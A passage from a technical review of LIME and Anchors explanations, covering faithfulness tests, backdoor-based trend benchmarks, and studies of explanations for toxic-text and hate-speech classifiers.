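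These numbers sound worse than they are, because an anchor is allowed to fail on 5% of perturbations, and here a single exception anywhere counted against it. Many possible inputs could also never occur in practice, as Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledges in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) used background knowledge to rule out such inputs. This removed some of the exceptions, but on most datasets some explanations still failed.

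Rules that always hold can be longer than the original anchors, averaging 9.0 conditions compared with 2.2 for the German credit data. Finding them also requires access to the model itself.

### The simulated users

Before trying the rules on 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on simulated users. They trained three classifiers (logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network) on each of three tabular datasets. A simulated user received the explanation of one decision and used it to predict the classifier's labels on new rows. Users with an anchor made predictions only when the rule applied, while users with LIME applied its weights to every row, however different from the original.

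Because LIME's linear model is only meant to be accurate near the example it explains, the researchers added a second LIME user who made a prediction only when the linear model's probability was above a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off on the test data, which no real user could do, until this user was as precise as the user with anchors. The table gives the range over the three classifiers.

| Dataset | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME applied to every row | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned cut-off |
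|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6–96.2% | 79.6–81.0% | 7.6–10.7% | 17.3–21.6% |
| Reoffending | 93.4–95.8% | 65.7–76.6% | 1.1–6.8% | 1.5–17.3% |
| Loans | 96.7–99.7% | 77.0–80.2% | 16.6–28.6% | 5.4–12.2% |

Anchors was far more precise than LIME when LIME's explanations were applied to every input. With the tuned cut-off, LIME had wider coverage in five of the nine cases and Anchors in four. So anchors don't necessarily apply to more inputs, but users know which inputs each anchor applies to.

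The test was favourable to the guarantee because the new rows came from the same datasets that supplied the perturbations. Even so, two of the three averages on the reoffending data were slightly below 95%. The simulation did not include text or images. Perturbed inputs of those kinds, such as comments full of placeholders or faces overlaid with other pictures, are much less like real inputs than the perturbed rows were.

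A single anchor usually covers few inputs. For the boosted trees on the reoffending data, one anchor covered 4.8% of new rows on average. Ten anchors chosen to cover as many rows as possible together covered about half, and such a set could give a developer a useful overview of a detector.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

If a decision is close to the boundary between two labels, almost any change can reverse it, so a rule needs many conditions to prevent that. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model expected to earn over $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age group and occupation, although the data had only twelve features. The anchor showed little except that the decision was close, and the researchers suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based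 Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) reran the 2018 experiments and found that the longest rule for each combination of dataset and classifier had between 12 and 17 conditions.

This is inconvenient for content moderation, because human moderators receive the uncertain comments, for which Anchors is most likely to return a long rule. Lowering the precision threshold would shorten the rules but make them less reliable. *ReasonX* (2026), which compares Anchors with another rule-based method, reports that raising the threshold reduced the coverage of Anchors' rules.

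Anchors found for two different comments can also conflict, so that a third comment satisfies one that predicts "toxic" and another that predicts "not toxic". Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because each anchor is highly precise and their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favours those with little overlap. If it happened, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

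Siala and colleagues found such conflicts in all twelve combinations of three datasets and four types of classifier. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the reoffending data, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on the loan data. More accurate classifiers tended to have fewer conflicts.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Siala and colleagues counted a conflict whenever some valid input could satisfy both rules, even if no such input was in the data. They excluded impossible inputs, such as one with a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not improbable ones. They also compared all the anchors for a validation set, rather than a small set chosen to avoid overlap. Their result shows that conflicts are possible everywhere they looked, but not how often an analyst would meet one. An analyst who reuses anchors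 from past cases as detection rules should still check them against each other, because the search for anchors does not.

### The cost of the search

A LIME user decides in advance how many copies to make, whereas the number of queries in Anchors depends on how many conditions the rule needs and how hard it is to separate the candidate rules. Ribeiro and colleagues reported times from a few seconds to a few minutes in 2018. Larger models take longer. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified the sentiment of film reviews.

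Their method reduces this by reusing earlier rules. For each input it explains from scratch, it stores an early, fairly general version of the rule with a precision of about 0.8. If a new input is similar to a stored one, the method swaps each condition in the stored rule for the closest feature of the new input, so that "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. It then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95.

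With Llama 3, the average time fell to 59 seconds and the number of samples fell by 87%. The speedup was only 1.7 to 2.1 times for the other classifiers in the main experiments, which were quicker to query. The rules for Llama 3 became somewhat longer, averaging 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored inputs that were not similar enough to the new input, which left the new rule with poorly suited conditions.

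The experiments also set δ at 0.6 instead of 0.05. By the formula for the guarantee, this requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold, so the time savings may be different at 0.05. Because each rule may start from an earlier one, the explanation of a comment can depend on which comments the system explained before it, and a moderator comparing two explanations of the same comment would have to allow for that.

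## How can faithfulness be tested when the true reasons are unknown?

Researchers can test faithfulness by explaining a classifier whose reasons they already know, or by altering the inputs of an ordinary classifier and checking whether its output responds as the explanation implies. They also often measure how stable explanations are and how well they agree with human judgement, although neither tests faithfulness directly.

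### Classifiers with known reasons

In an early test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers simple enough to read. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews to judge whether each review was positive, and restricted the models to at most ten words per decision. LIME then listed ten words for each test review, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the words the model used that LIME listed. Average recall was above 90% for both types of model on both sets of reviews.

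A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged, so the method has no basis for choosing which word to remove. LIME removes many words at once, which probably helps.

High recall on these models does not guarantee high recall on a large detector, which may combine hundreds of features. Recall also ignores the weights, so a list with the right ten words and every sign reversed would still score 100%.

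### Removal tests

When nobody knows the reasons, the usual test is to remove the features that an explanation names and see how far the model's output changes. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call one version descriptive accuracy:

$$\text{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here c is the class the model originally predicted, and x₁ to x_k are the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The formula gives the model's score for class c with those features removed. Warnecke and colleagues plot this score against k and calculate the area under the curve. If the explanation is good, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area is better.

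For the toy comment "you absolute idiot", LIME ranks "idiot" first, and removing it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.05. If an explanation ranked "absolute" first and "you" second, removing the words in that order would leave the score at 0.9 after the first removal and 0.5 after the second.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for explanations of text models, introduced a pair of measures for a set of words R that an explanation selects:

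$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop from the model's original score, s(x), when R is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from s(x) when only R remains, so lower is better, despite the name. The table gives both for the toy comment.

| Words the explanation selects | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
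|---|---|---|
| "absolute" | 0 | 0.85 |
| "you" | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "idiot" | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "idiot" and "you" | 0.85 | 0 |
| all three | 0.85 | 0 |

An explanation that selects the whole comment gets the best possible value on both measures but explains nothing, so only explanations of similar length can be compared fairly.

These tests use the ranking of the features and ignore the size of the weights. Infidelity, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss alongside the other two, does use the weights:

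$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For a comment, φ is the list of weights and I marks the words to remove. The first term, φᵀI, adds up the weights of the removed words to give the drop that the explanation predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

In the toy example, LIME's weights for "idiot" and "you" each understate by 0.20 the drop in score when that word is removed. Over all eight versions of the comment, the infidelity is 0.02. A looser check, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls functional faithfulness, compares the sum of all the weights with the total change from a baseline such as the empty text. LIME passes this check exactly, because its weights add up to 0.85 and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The check doesn't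 detect the errors for the two words because it tests only the total, not how the weights divide it.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a coarser version of this idea for classifiers that people can't interpret directly. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and tested whether removing them changed the classifier's label. A simulated reader predicted this by subtracting those words' weights from LIME's linear model. Its predictions matched the classifier's behavior more often than those of simulated readers using any of the three other methods compared.

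Averages like these also depend on which altered inputs the tester includes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates to a neural network with two input features, at 50 points where the network was almost undecided. The average squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 of the point. Only about 4% of the test points fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the network and 0 means no better than a constant guess, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the point. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence about the input being explained. Burger's surrogates gave all samples equal weight, though, and a closeness weight like LIME's might have improved the fit near the point.

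The crudest removal test counts label changes. Fan and colleagues switch each of the top k features in the explanation of an Android app, so that an app with a certain permission loses it, for example. They define effectiveness as the share of apps whose label then changes. LIME did best on this test in both of their tasks, detecting malware and sorting it into families, but this is weaker evidence of an advantage over Anchors than it appears.

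### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary if the decision would change without it, and sufficient if the decision would stay the same as long as the feature remained, whatever happened to the rest of the input. The label-flip test checks whether the features are necessary, but an anchor is only meant to be sufficient, which is how Fan and colleagues define it.

Suppose that the toy classifier treats "moron" the same as "idiot", that the cut-off for toxic is 0.5, and that the comment is "idiot, you moron". The word "idiot" alone is a perfect anchor, since any version of the comment that contains it scores at least 0.5. But deleting "idiot" leaves "you moron", which scores 0.9, so the anchor fails the label-flip test. LIME gives "idiot" and "moron" 0.325 each and "you" 0.30, if it weights all the perturbed copies equally. Deleting its top two words leaves only "you", which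 scores 0.05, so LIME passes the test and the anchor doesn't, although both explanations are right about the classifier.

Explanation length matters too. Fan and colleagues tried values of k up to 20, while the average anchor for malware detection had 2.9 to 5.4 conditions, depending on the dataset, so at higher values of k the test switched many more features for LIME than for Anchors.

The same comment shows how comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. If an explanation can select only one word, comprehensiveness favours "you" (0.40) over "idiot" (0), because "moron" keeps the toxicity score just as high when "idiot" is removed. Sufficiency favours "idiot" (0.40) over "you" (0.85), because "you" alone is harmless. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

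A fairer test of an anchor would keep the features in the rule, change the others and measure how often the detector's label stays the same. This is the rule's precision, but it should be measured on inputs that the search for the rule did not use.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, report each word's necessity and sufficiency separately. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be highly necessary for an ideal hate-speech classifier, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not sufficient, since just mentioning women is harmless. To estimate necessity, they replace the word, sometimes together with others, and count how often the label changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others and count how often the label stays the same.

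A single weight can miss the distinction between necessary and sufficient features. One classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, and the word "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.74, but its average LIME weight was about zero. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many common post-hoc methods fail to identify either kind of feature reliably.

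### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests have the same weakness as LIME's blanked-out patches. The score may fall because the altered input is unlike the model's training data, rather than because the model has lost information it was using.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how serious this can be. The researchers removed the 10% of each image's features that an explanation ranked highest, measured the drop in the model's probability for its original label, and compared it with the drop from removing a random 10%. The table shows the results for LIME and Integrated Gradients on three sets of images.

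| Images | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 62% | 58% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 27% | 51% | 65% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 43% | 67% | 67% |

On the digits, the test works as intended. On CIFAR-10, choosing features at random beat all ten explanation methods. He and colleagues call this random dominance, and since a random choice cannot be a good explanation, they conclude that the test has broken down. They suspect that the altered images differ too much from the training data. A program for detecting unfamiliar images flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 64% of those with features removed. Two other traditional tests paste the important features onto a black image or onto a picture from another class. The program flagged almost 100% of the images with a black background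 and 59% of those with a background from another class.

Random dominance was milder for text and security tasks, but still appeared for an Android malware detector and a detector of vulnerable code. In one code snippet, deleting the 20% of words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. A removal score is therefore hard to interpret without the result of random removal for comparison.

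Several methods try to make the altered inputs less strange to the model. ROAR also removes the important features from the training data and retrains the model, but He and colleagues point out that the new model may keep its accuracy by using weaker clues that remain. It is also no longer the model that needed explaining. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the removed pixels with noisy estimates. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI in vehicles, prefers ROAD to ROAR for that reason. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model, training it a little further so that inputs with missing parts are more familiar to it.

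For text, Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with a language model. They first used BERT, but it often guessed the original word, which made predictable words appear unimportant. They then trained a different model on neutral comments only, because it might otherwise have written new abuse around the word under test, making that word appear responsible for the toxicity. The replacements were varied but not always fluent.

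Even with realistic replacements, a faithfulness test can remove more information for one explanation than for another, depending on how widely each spreads importance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out this problem and proposes correcting for the expected loss of information, so that a method does not score well or badly merely because the test removed more for it.

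### Stability

An analyst who gets a different explanation each time has little reason to trust any of them. Warnecke and colleagues measure stability by explaining the same input three times and calculating the overlap between the top k features of two runs:

$$\text{IS}(i, j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

T_i and T_j are the sets of top features from the two runs. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no features in common.

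Fan and colleagues change the model slightly by training random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which perform almost identically, and compare their explanations of the same app. The similarity score is twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of the two explanations, because anchors differ in length. LIME scored about 0.85 on most of Fan and colleagues' datasets but below 0.5 on all four of Warnecke and colleagues' systems. The studies differ in their models and data, and Warnecke and colleagues used only 500 perturbations per explanation, a tenth of the LIME package's default for text and tables.

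Fan and colleagues also measure robustness. They calculate how similar an app's explanation is to those of apps with the same predicted label, and subtract its average similarity to the explanations of all other apps. A high value is good if the classifier flags malware of one family for the same reasons, but the test cannot check that assumption.

An explanation method can be stable without being faithful. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture, which would return the same "explanation" whatever the classifier did. Two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different features, in which case a faithful method should give different explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) therefore tests LIME across a whole set of equally good models. On a rank-based faithfulness score, where random explanations get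 about 0, LIME averaged 0.71 for house prices and 0.31 for wine quality.

### Marked words and edited regions

Another common test compares an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as toxic, or with the edited part of a picture. *ERASER* includes human-marked passages for this purpose. The score typically measures overlap, and higher is better.

Comparing explanations with human annotations measures plausibility. If annotators mark "you" and "idiot" but a classifier reacts only to "idiot", the faithful explanation scores lower for leaving out "you". Similarly, a detector of manipulated faces may rely on compression traces in the background, so a faithful explanation would not highlight the edited mouth.

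Overlap between an explanation and a marked region measures faithfulness when the tester knows that the classifier uses that region. One way to arrange this is to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. The model learns to assign that label whenever the square appears, so a faithful explanation should point to the square. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses such backdoors in a removal test, which replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image. If the explanation correctly identifies the trigger, the result should be close to the clean image.

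### Trend tests

He and colleagues built on backdoors to avoid both random dominance and unfamiliar inputs. Their three tests follow a gradual change in a model or an input and check whether the explanation changes in step with it. They measure this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they move in opposite directions.

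- The evolving-model-with-backdoor test trains a backdoor into a finished model and saves copies along the way. As training goes on, the model assigns the backdoor's label with growing probability. The tester records how much of the trigger appears among the explanation's top 10% of features for each copy, and correlates this with the probability.
- The partial-trigger test keeps the backdoored model fixed and adds the trigger to a clean input piece by piece, from 10% to 100%. Again, the explanation should cover more of the trigger as the probability of the backdoor's label rises.
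- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. It saves copies of a model during ordinary training and records how much the loss, the measure of the model's error, changes from one copy to the next. Explanations should change a lot while the loss is changing a lot, and settle down when it does.

The researchers tried ten explanation methods on image classifiers, film reviews, malicious PDF files, Android malware and vulnerable code. The trigger was a harmless sentence about having watched the film last year for the reviews, and 20 instructions that do nothing for the Android apps. On CIFAR-10, Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the picture, averaged 0.71 over the three tests, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 and LIME averaged 0.51. Anchors, which the researchers added in a separate experiment on stability, averaged only 0.23. LIME and Anchors were both hard to manipulate with small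 changes to the CIFAR-10 images, which again shows that an explanation can be stable but poor.

To check the trend tests, He and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes at the coast and cats in bedrooms. It classified 90% of the pictures correctly from the background alone, but only 58% from the cat or aeroplane alone, so it had mostly learned the backgrounds. The tests ranked a variant of Integrated Gradients above the original, and the variant's explanations did match the backgrounds much better (a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.25). This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model and two explanation methods.

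The trend tests also have weaknesses. Correlation ignores how much of the trigger an explanation covers overall, so an explanation that covered 2% at first and 4% at the end could score close to 1 if its coverage rose in step with the model. The researchers also replaced saved models that strayed from the expected trend, although they report that this was rarely necessary. The tests may score Anchors too low, since a rule needs only enough of the trigger to fix the label and can leave out the rest.

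Trend tests require control over training. An outside researcher cannot plant a backdoor in Perspective API or obtain its earlier versions, and so can only run removal tests on it. A developer who runs trend tests learns how well an explanation method performs on average on specially trained models, not whether the explanation of a particular alert is right.

### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness disagree because the concept leaves open which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They want evaluators to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they deny credit, stating the principal reasons for the decision.

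The same approach would suit detectors. Someone who wants to know how to change a comment that a platform removed needs the words that were necessary for the detector's decision, so comprehensiveness or a label-flip test is appropriate. An analyst who wants to turn an explanation into a rule for catching similar malware needs features that are sufficient for detection, and should measure the rule's precision on new files.

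## How faithful are explanations of toxic-text classifiers?

Researchers have tested LIME on toxic text mainly by removing the words it highlights and by comparing those words with the ones people marked as toxic. The results vary widely, partly because the second test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. There seem to be no published tests of Anchors on toxic text.

LIME explains a toxicity score by shading the words that raised it in one colour and the words that lowered it in another, usually beside a list of weights. Sjöstedt's master's thesis, *Explaining the Predictions of Text Toxicity Classifiers* (2021), shows a comment in which "stupid" and "terrorist" have positive weights and "people" has a negative one. Anchors would instead show a rule with its precision and coverage.

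### Accurate classifiers that react to the wrong words

Mahajan, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI approach towards Toxic Comment Classification*, trained seven classifiers on a mixture of Wikipedia comments, tweets and YouTube comments. All seven were between 93% and 96% accurate, which gave little basis for choosing one. The researchers therefore wrote twelve comments and looked at LIME's explanations of how each classifier labelled them.

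Logistic regression, with 96% accuracy, labelled "Well done dude!" as toxic. LIME showed that "dude" had pushed the score up. The random forest made the opposite kind of mistake: it passed "You are truly a horrible person" as harmless, and LIME gave "horrible" a weight towards "non-toxic". The researchers rejected both and chose a neural network that reads words in order. It had the same accuracy as logistic regression and the same F1 score for toxic comments, 0.90. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.)

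The wrong labels alone would have revealed these classifiers' faults, but LIME showed which words were responsible. Logistic regression is a linear model, so anyone could confirm the finding about "dude" by reading the word's weight. The researchers' final choice of the network is less convincing, because they preferred it partly for its "intuitive" explanations, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness. The network also missed the threat "I will end your life", and "mother" and "black" still pushed its scores towards "toxic", although enough other words could outweigh them.

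Accuracy can also be high simply because most comments are harmless. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 20,000 comments from news sites. It classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but only 316 of the 4,000 were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. The model caught 196 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth explained selected decisions with Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other words. In the false alarms they examined, the explanation often centred on a single swear word or political term.

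### Removing words from hate and counter speech

*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of methods in this area. Counter speech answers hateful messages, for example with facts or humour. The researchers trained a separate copy of BERT, another pretrained language model, on each of two datasets. The first contains 13,922 YouTube comments, about half of them counter speech. The second contains 1,513 replies to hateful tweets, of which 1,290 are counter speech and 223 support the hate.

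The classifiers were 73% accurate on the comments and 86% accurate on the replies. About 85% of the replies were counter speech, so a classifier could do nearly as well on them by always giving that answer.

Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the study included two methods that depend on the model's internals. GlobEnc traces how much each part of the text influences the output through the attention and other components of every layer. ProtoTEx builds a model that compares each input with prototypes, which stand for groups of similar training examples, and explains its answer with the closest examples. The ProtoTEx model had an accuracy of about 52%, hardly better than guessing, and sometimes explained its answer with examples from another class. The researchers left it out of the remaining tests.

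For the removal test, they used texts of 10 to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only texts in which each of the three remaining methods gave at least four tokens a positive score, which left 535 comments and 55 replies. Then they removed the four highest-ranked tokens one by one and recorded how the model's probability for the class changed.

Removing the tokens that LIME marked as important lowered the probability more clearly than removing those marked by the other methods, especially on the replies. With Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc, the probability sometimes fell and sometimes rose. The researchers also correlated each token's score with the change in probability when it was removed. A good explanation should give a strongly negative correlation. On the replies, the median was -0.54 for LIME, -0.39 for GlobEnc and -0.16 for Integrated Gradients. On the comments, the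 correlations for GlobEnc and Integrated Gradients were spread over the whole range, while LIME's formed two clusters, the larger of them negative.

But the median change in probability was around zero for all three methods on both datasets, so removing a token ranked among the top four made almost no difference for a typical text. Böck and colleagues suggest that the rest of a split word may still carry its meaning, or that a second swear word may keep the score high after the first is removed. They did not compare these results with random removal, which He and colleagues found could beat real explanations on some data. LIME also had an advantage in this test because it chooses words by deleting words and measuring the change in score, as the test does. An earlier study of sentiment classifiers, which Böck and colleagues cite, ranked Integrated Gradients above LIME.

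Removal tests are even harder to interpret for harmless comments. In *An innovative methodology to experimentally compare explainable AI solutions*, another master's thesis, Sinapi (2021) explained a toxicity classifier's decisions on 100 comments, half of them with a toxicity rating of 0.5 or less. The test removed the highlighted words and gave an explanation a high score if removing a few words was enough to change the prediction. About 65% of LIME's explanations scored below 0.1, compared with about 70% for SHAP and 60% for T-EBAnO, a white-box method. Sinapi attributes much of this to the task, because a clean comment seldom contains words whose removal would make it toxic. If LIME's explanations scored below 0.1 for all 50 of the less toxic comments, they did so for only about 15 of the 50 more toxic ones, or 30%.

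### What users made of the explanations

Böck and colleagues also ran an online user study with two tasks, using the YouTube comments. In the first task, participants guessed the classifier's answer for five comments, initially from the text alone and then with explanations from LIME, Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc in random order. All the explanations used the same colours so that participants could not tell which method had produced them.

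Participants guessed correctly more often with explanations, by at least 12.9 percentage points. Integrated Gradients helped most, by 2.9 points more than LIME or GlobEnc. But participants were also least confident with Integrated Gradients. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 3.6 with the text alone, 3.5 with GlobEnc, 3.0 with LIME and 2.7 with Integrated Gradients. The researchers had not expected this and left it for further study.

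The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but the test could not show whether explanations reveal a classifier's mistakes. The classifier was right about all five comments, so anyone who judged a comment correctly would also predict the classifier's output. Participants also saw the same five comments each time, first without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading them.

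In the second task, participants saw five other comments with the true label, the predicted label and each method's explanation in its original design. They rated how understandable, sufficient, trustworthy, satisfying and helpful the explanations were, from 1 to 5. LIME's averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.4, those of Integrated Gradients from 2.5 to 3.0 and GlobEnc's from 2.0 to 2.8. LIME's lead was statistically significant over GlobEnc on all five ratings and, narrowly, over Integrated Gradients on all but satisfaction. The best averages were only slightly above the middle of the scale. The ratings also depended on how each method displayed its results, and participants rated LIME higher although Integrated Gradients had done more to help people predict the classifier's output.

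### Agreement with words that people marked

Sjöstedt's thesis compares LIME's explanations of five classifiers with the judgement of human annotators. Each classifier was trained on 280,000 comments from the collection of news-site comments that Dhara and Sheth used. For the comparison, Sjöstedt used a separate set of 2,000 toxic comments in which annotators had highlighted the toxic parts. Sjöstedt kept only words to which LIME gave a positive weight, and chose how many to keep for each comment so that their weights added up as closely as possible to the classifier's score.

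The first measure was the overlap, counted in characters, between LIME's words and the parts annotators highlighted. In one comment, LIME and the annotators both picked out only "idiots", which gave an F1 of 1. In another, LIME found "Mexicans" and "rapists" but missed "drug dealers", which gave a precision of 1, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.71.

The second measure compared LIME's weight for each word with the share of annotators who had marked it. In Sjöstedt's example, the comment "Screw you", two thirds of the annotators marked "Screw" and one third marked "you", while LIME's weights were 0.45 and 0.11. The average squared difference is 0.046, and lower is better.

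| Classifier | F1 for detecting toxic comments | F1 for LIME's words | Squared error of LIME's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.08 | 0.536 | 0.191 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.607 | 0.170 |
| Random forest | 0.53 | 0.578 | 0.133 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.62 | 0.612 | 0.140 |
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.611 | 0.085 |

Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies word probabilities, caught only 4% of toxic comments, yet the words LIME picked to explain its predictions matched the annotators' words almost as well as those it picked for BERT. Almost any classifier trained on toxic comments will learn that insults raise the score, so a moderate match is easy to achieve and reveals little about either the classifier or the explanation.

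The weights separated the classifiers more clearly. Classifiers that were better at detecting toxic comments tended to have smaller errors, with a rank correlation of -0.9. Sjöstedt concludes that better classifiers produce better explanations, but this rests on only five classifiers, and the measure itself may favour the better ones. A LIME weight is roughly a change in score, while an annotator share counts people, so the two need not be equal even when the explanation is faithful. A classifier that rarely gives high scores will have small weights, and therefore large errors, even if LIME describes it perfectly.

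The usual benchmark for hate speech is *HateXplain* (2020), which contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words behind their decision. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agreement on the marked words was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For a set of Portuguese comments with two expert annotators, it was 0.62. An explanation that matched one annotator's words exactly would therefore still differ from the others' in many posts.

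Changing the classifier can also bring LIME's explanations closer to the words that people marked. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a way to train a classifier to rely more on those words, and uses LIME to explain its predictions. Compared with the HateXplain team's own BERT model, which also learned from the marked words, the new classifier had better agreement with the annotators and better sufficiency, but worse accuracy and comprehensiveness.

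More recently, *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found LIME much weaker on the HateXplain posts. The researchers trained classifiers to match the words annotators had marked, using a different explanation method for each. They also used posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The table shows the overlap between the explanation's words and the annotators' words (the number both chose divided by the number either chose), and the drop in the classifier's confidence when the explanation's top words are removed. Gradient × Input and attention are both white-box methods.

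| Method | Overlap, HateXplain | Drop, HateXplain | Overlap, Hinglish | Drop, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

On the English posts LIME came last on both measures, the reverse of its result in the removal test by Böck and colleagues. But to save time, Qureshi and colleagues gave LIME only 128 altered copies per post instead of the package's default of 5,000. LIME was also limited to fewer than ten words, while the other methods could name up to 25, and removing more words usually lowers the classifier's confidence further. Each method explained its own classifier, which may account for some of the differences. On the Hinglish posts LIME had the best overlap, even though it treats each word as a whole and often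 missed parts of compound slurs.

### How far the kernel width moves the score

LIME's results also depend on the kernel width, which sets how local the explanation is. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, tried five widths on a hate-speech classifier trained on HateXplain posts and on a film-review classifier. Their faithfulness score is the percentage of texts that keep their label when the classifier receives only the ten words the explanation selected.

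| Kernel width | Hate speech | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| 25 (default) | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 69.0% |
| 35 | 80.6% | 70.0% |

Across widths, the scores differ by less than three points on hate speech, where the default is the worst choice, and by twelve points on film reviews. Neither column rises or falls steadily with width, so a user could not guess a good width in advance. Sjöstedt also found that the width had only a minor effect on agreement with the annotators. Social media posts are usually so short that ten words may be most of a post, which leaves less room for the width to matter.

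Vo and colleagues chose the best width for each dataset before comparing methods. With this tuning, LIME scored 80.6% on hate speech, behind their own method at 93.0% but ahead of three others, which scored between 66% and 75%. The score measures something close to sufficiency, not whether LIME's weights are right or whether the classifier needed all ten words. On hate speech, 38% of the words LIME selected were punctuation or very common words such as "the", so some may have been selected only to fill the list.

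### Broken sentences and LIME-LLM

Ten words taken out of a post rarely form a sentence, and the same is true of the copies of the post that LIME uses to fit its weights. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". The classifier's score for such a fragment may be unreliable, as it may be for a picture with blanked-out patches.

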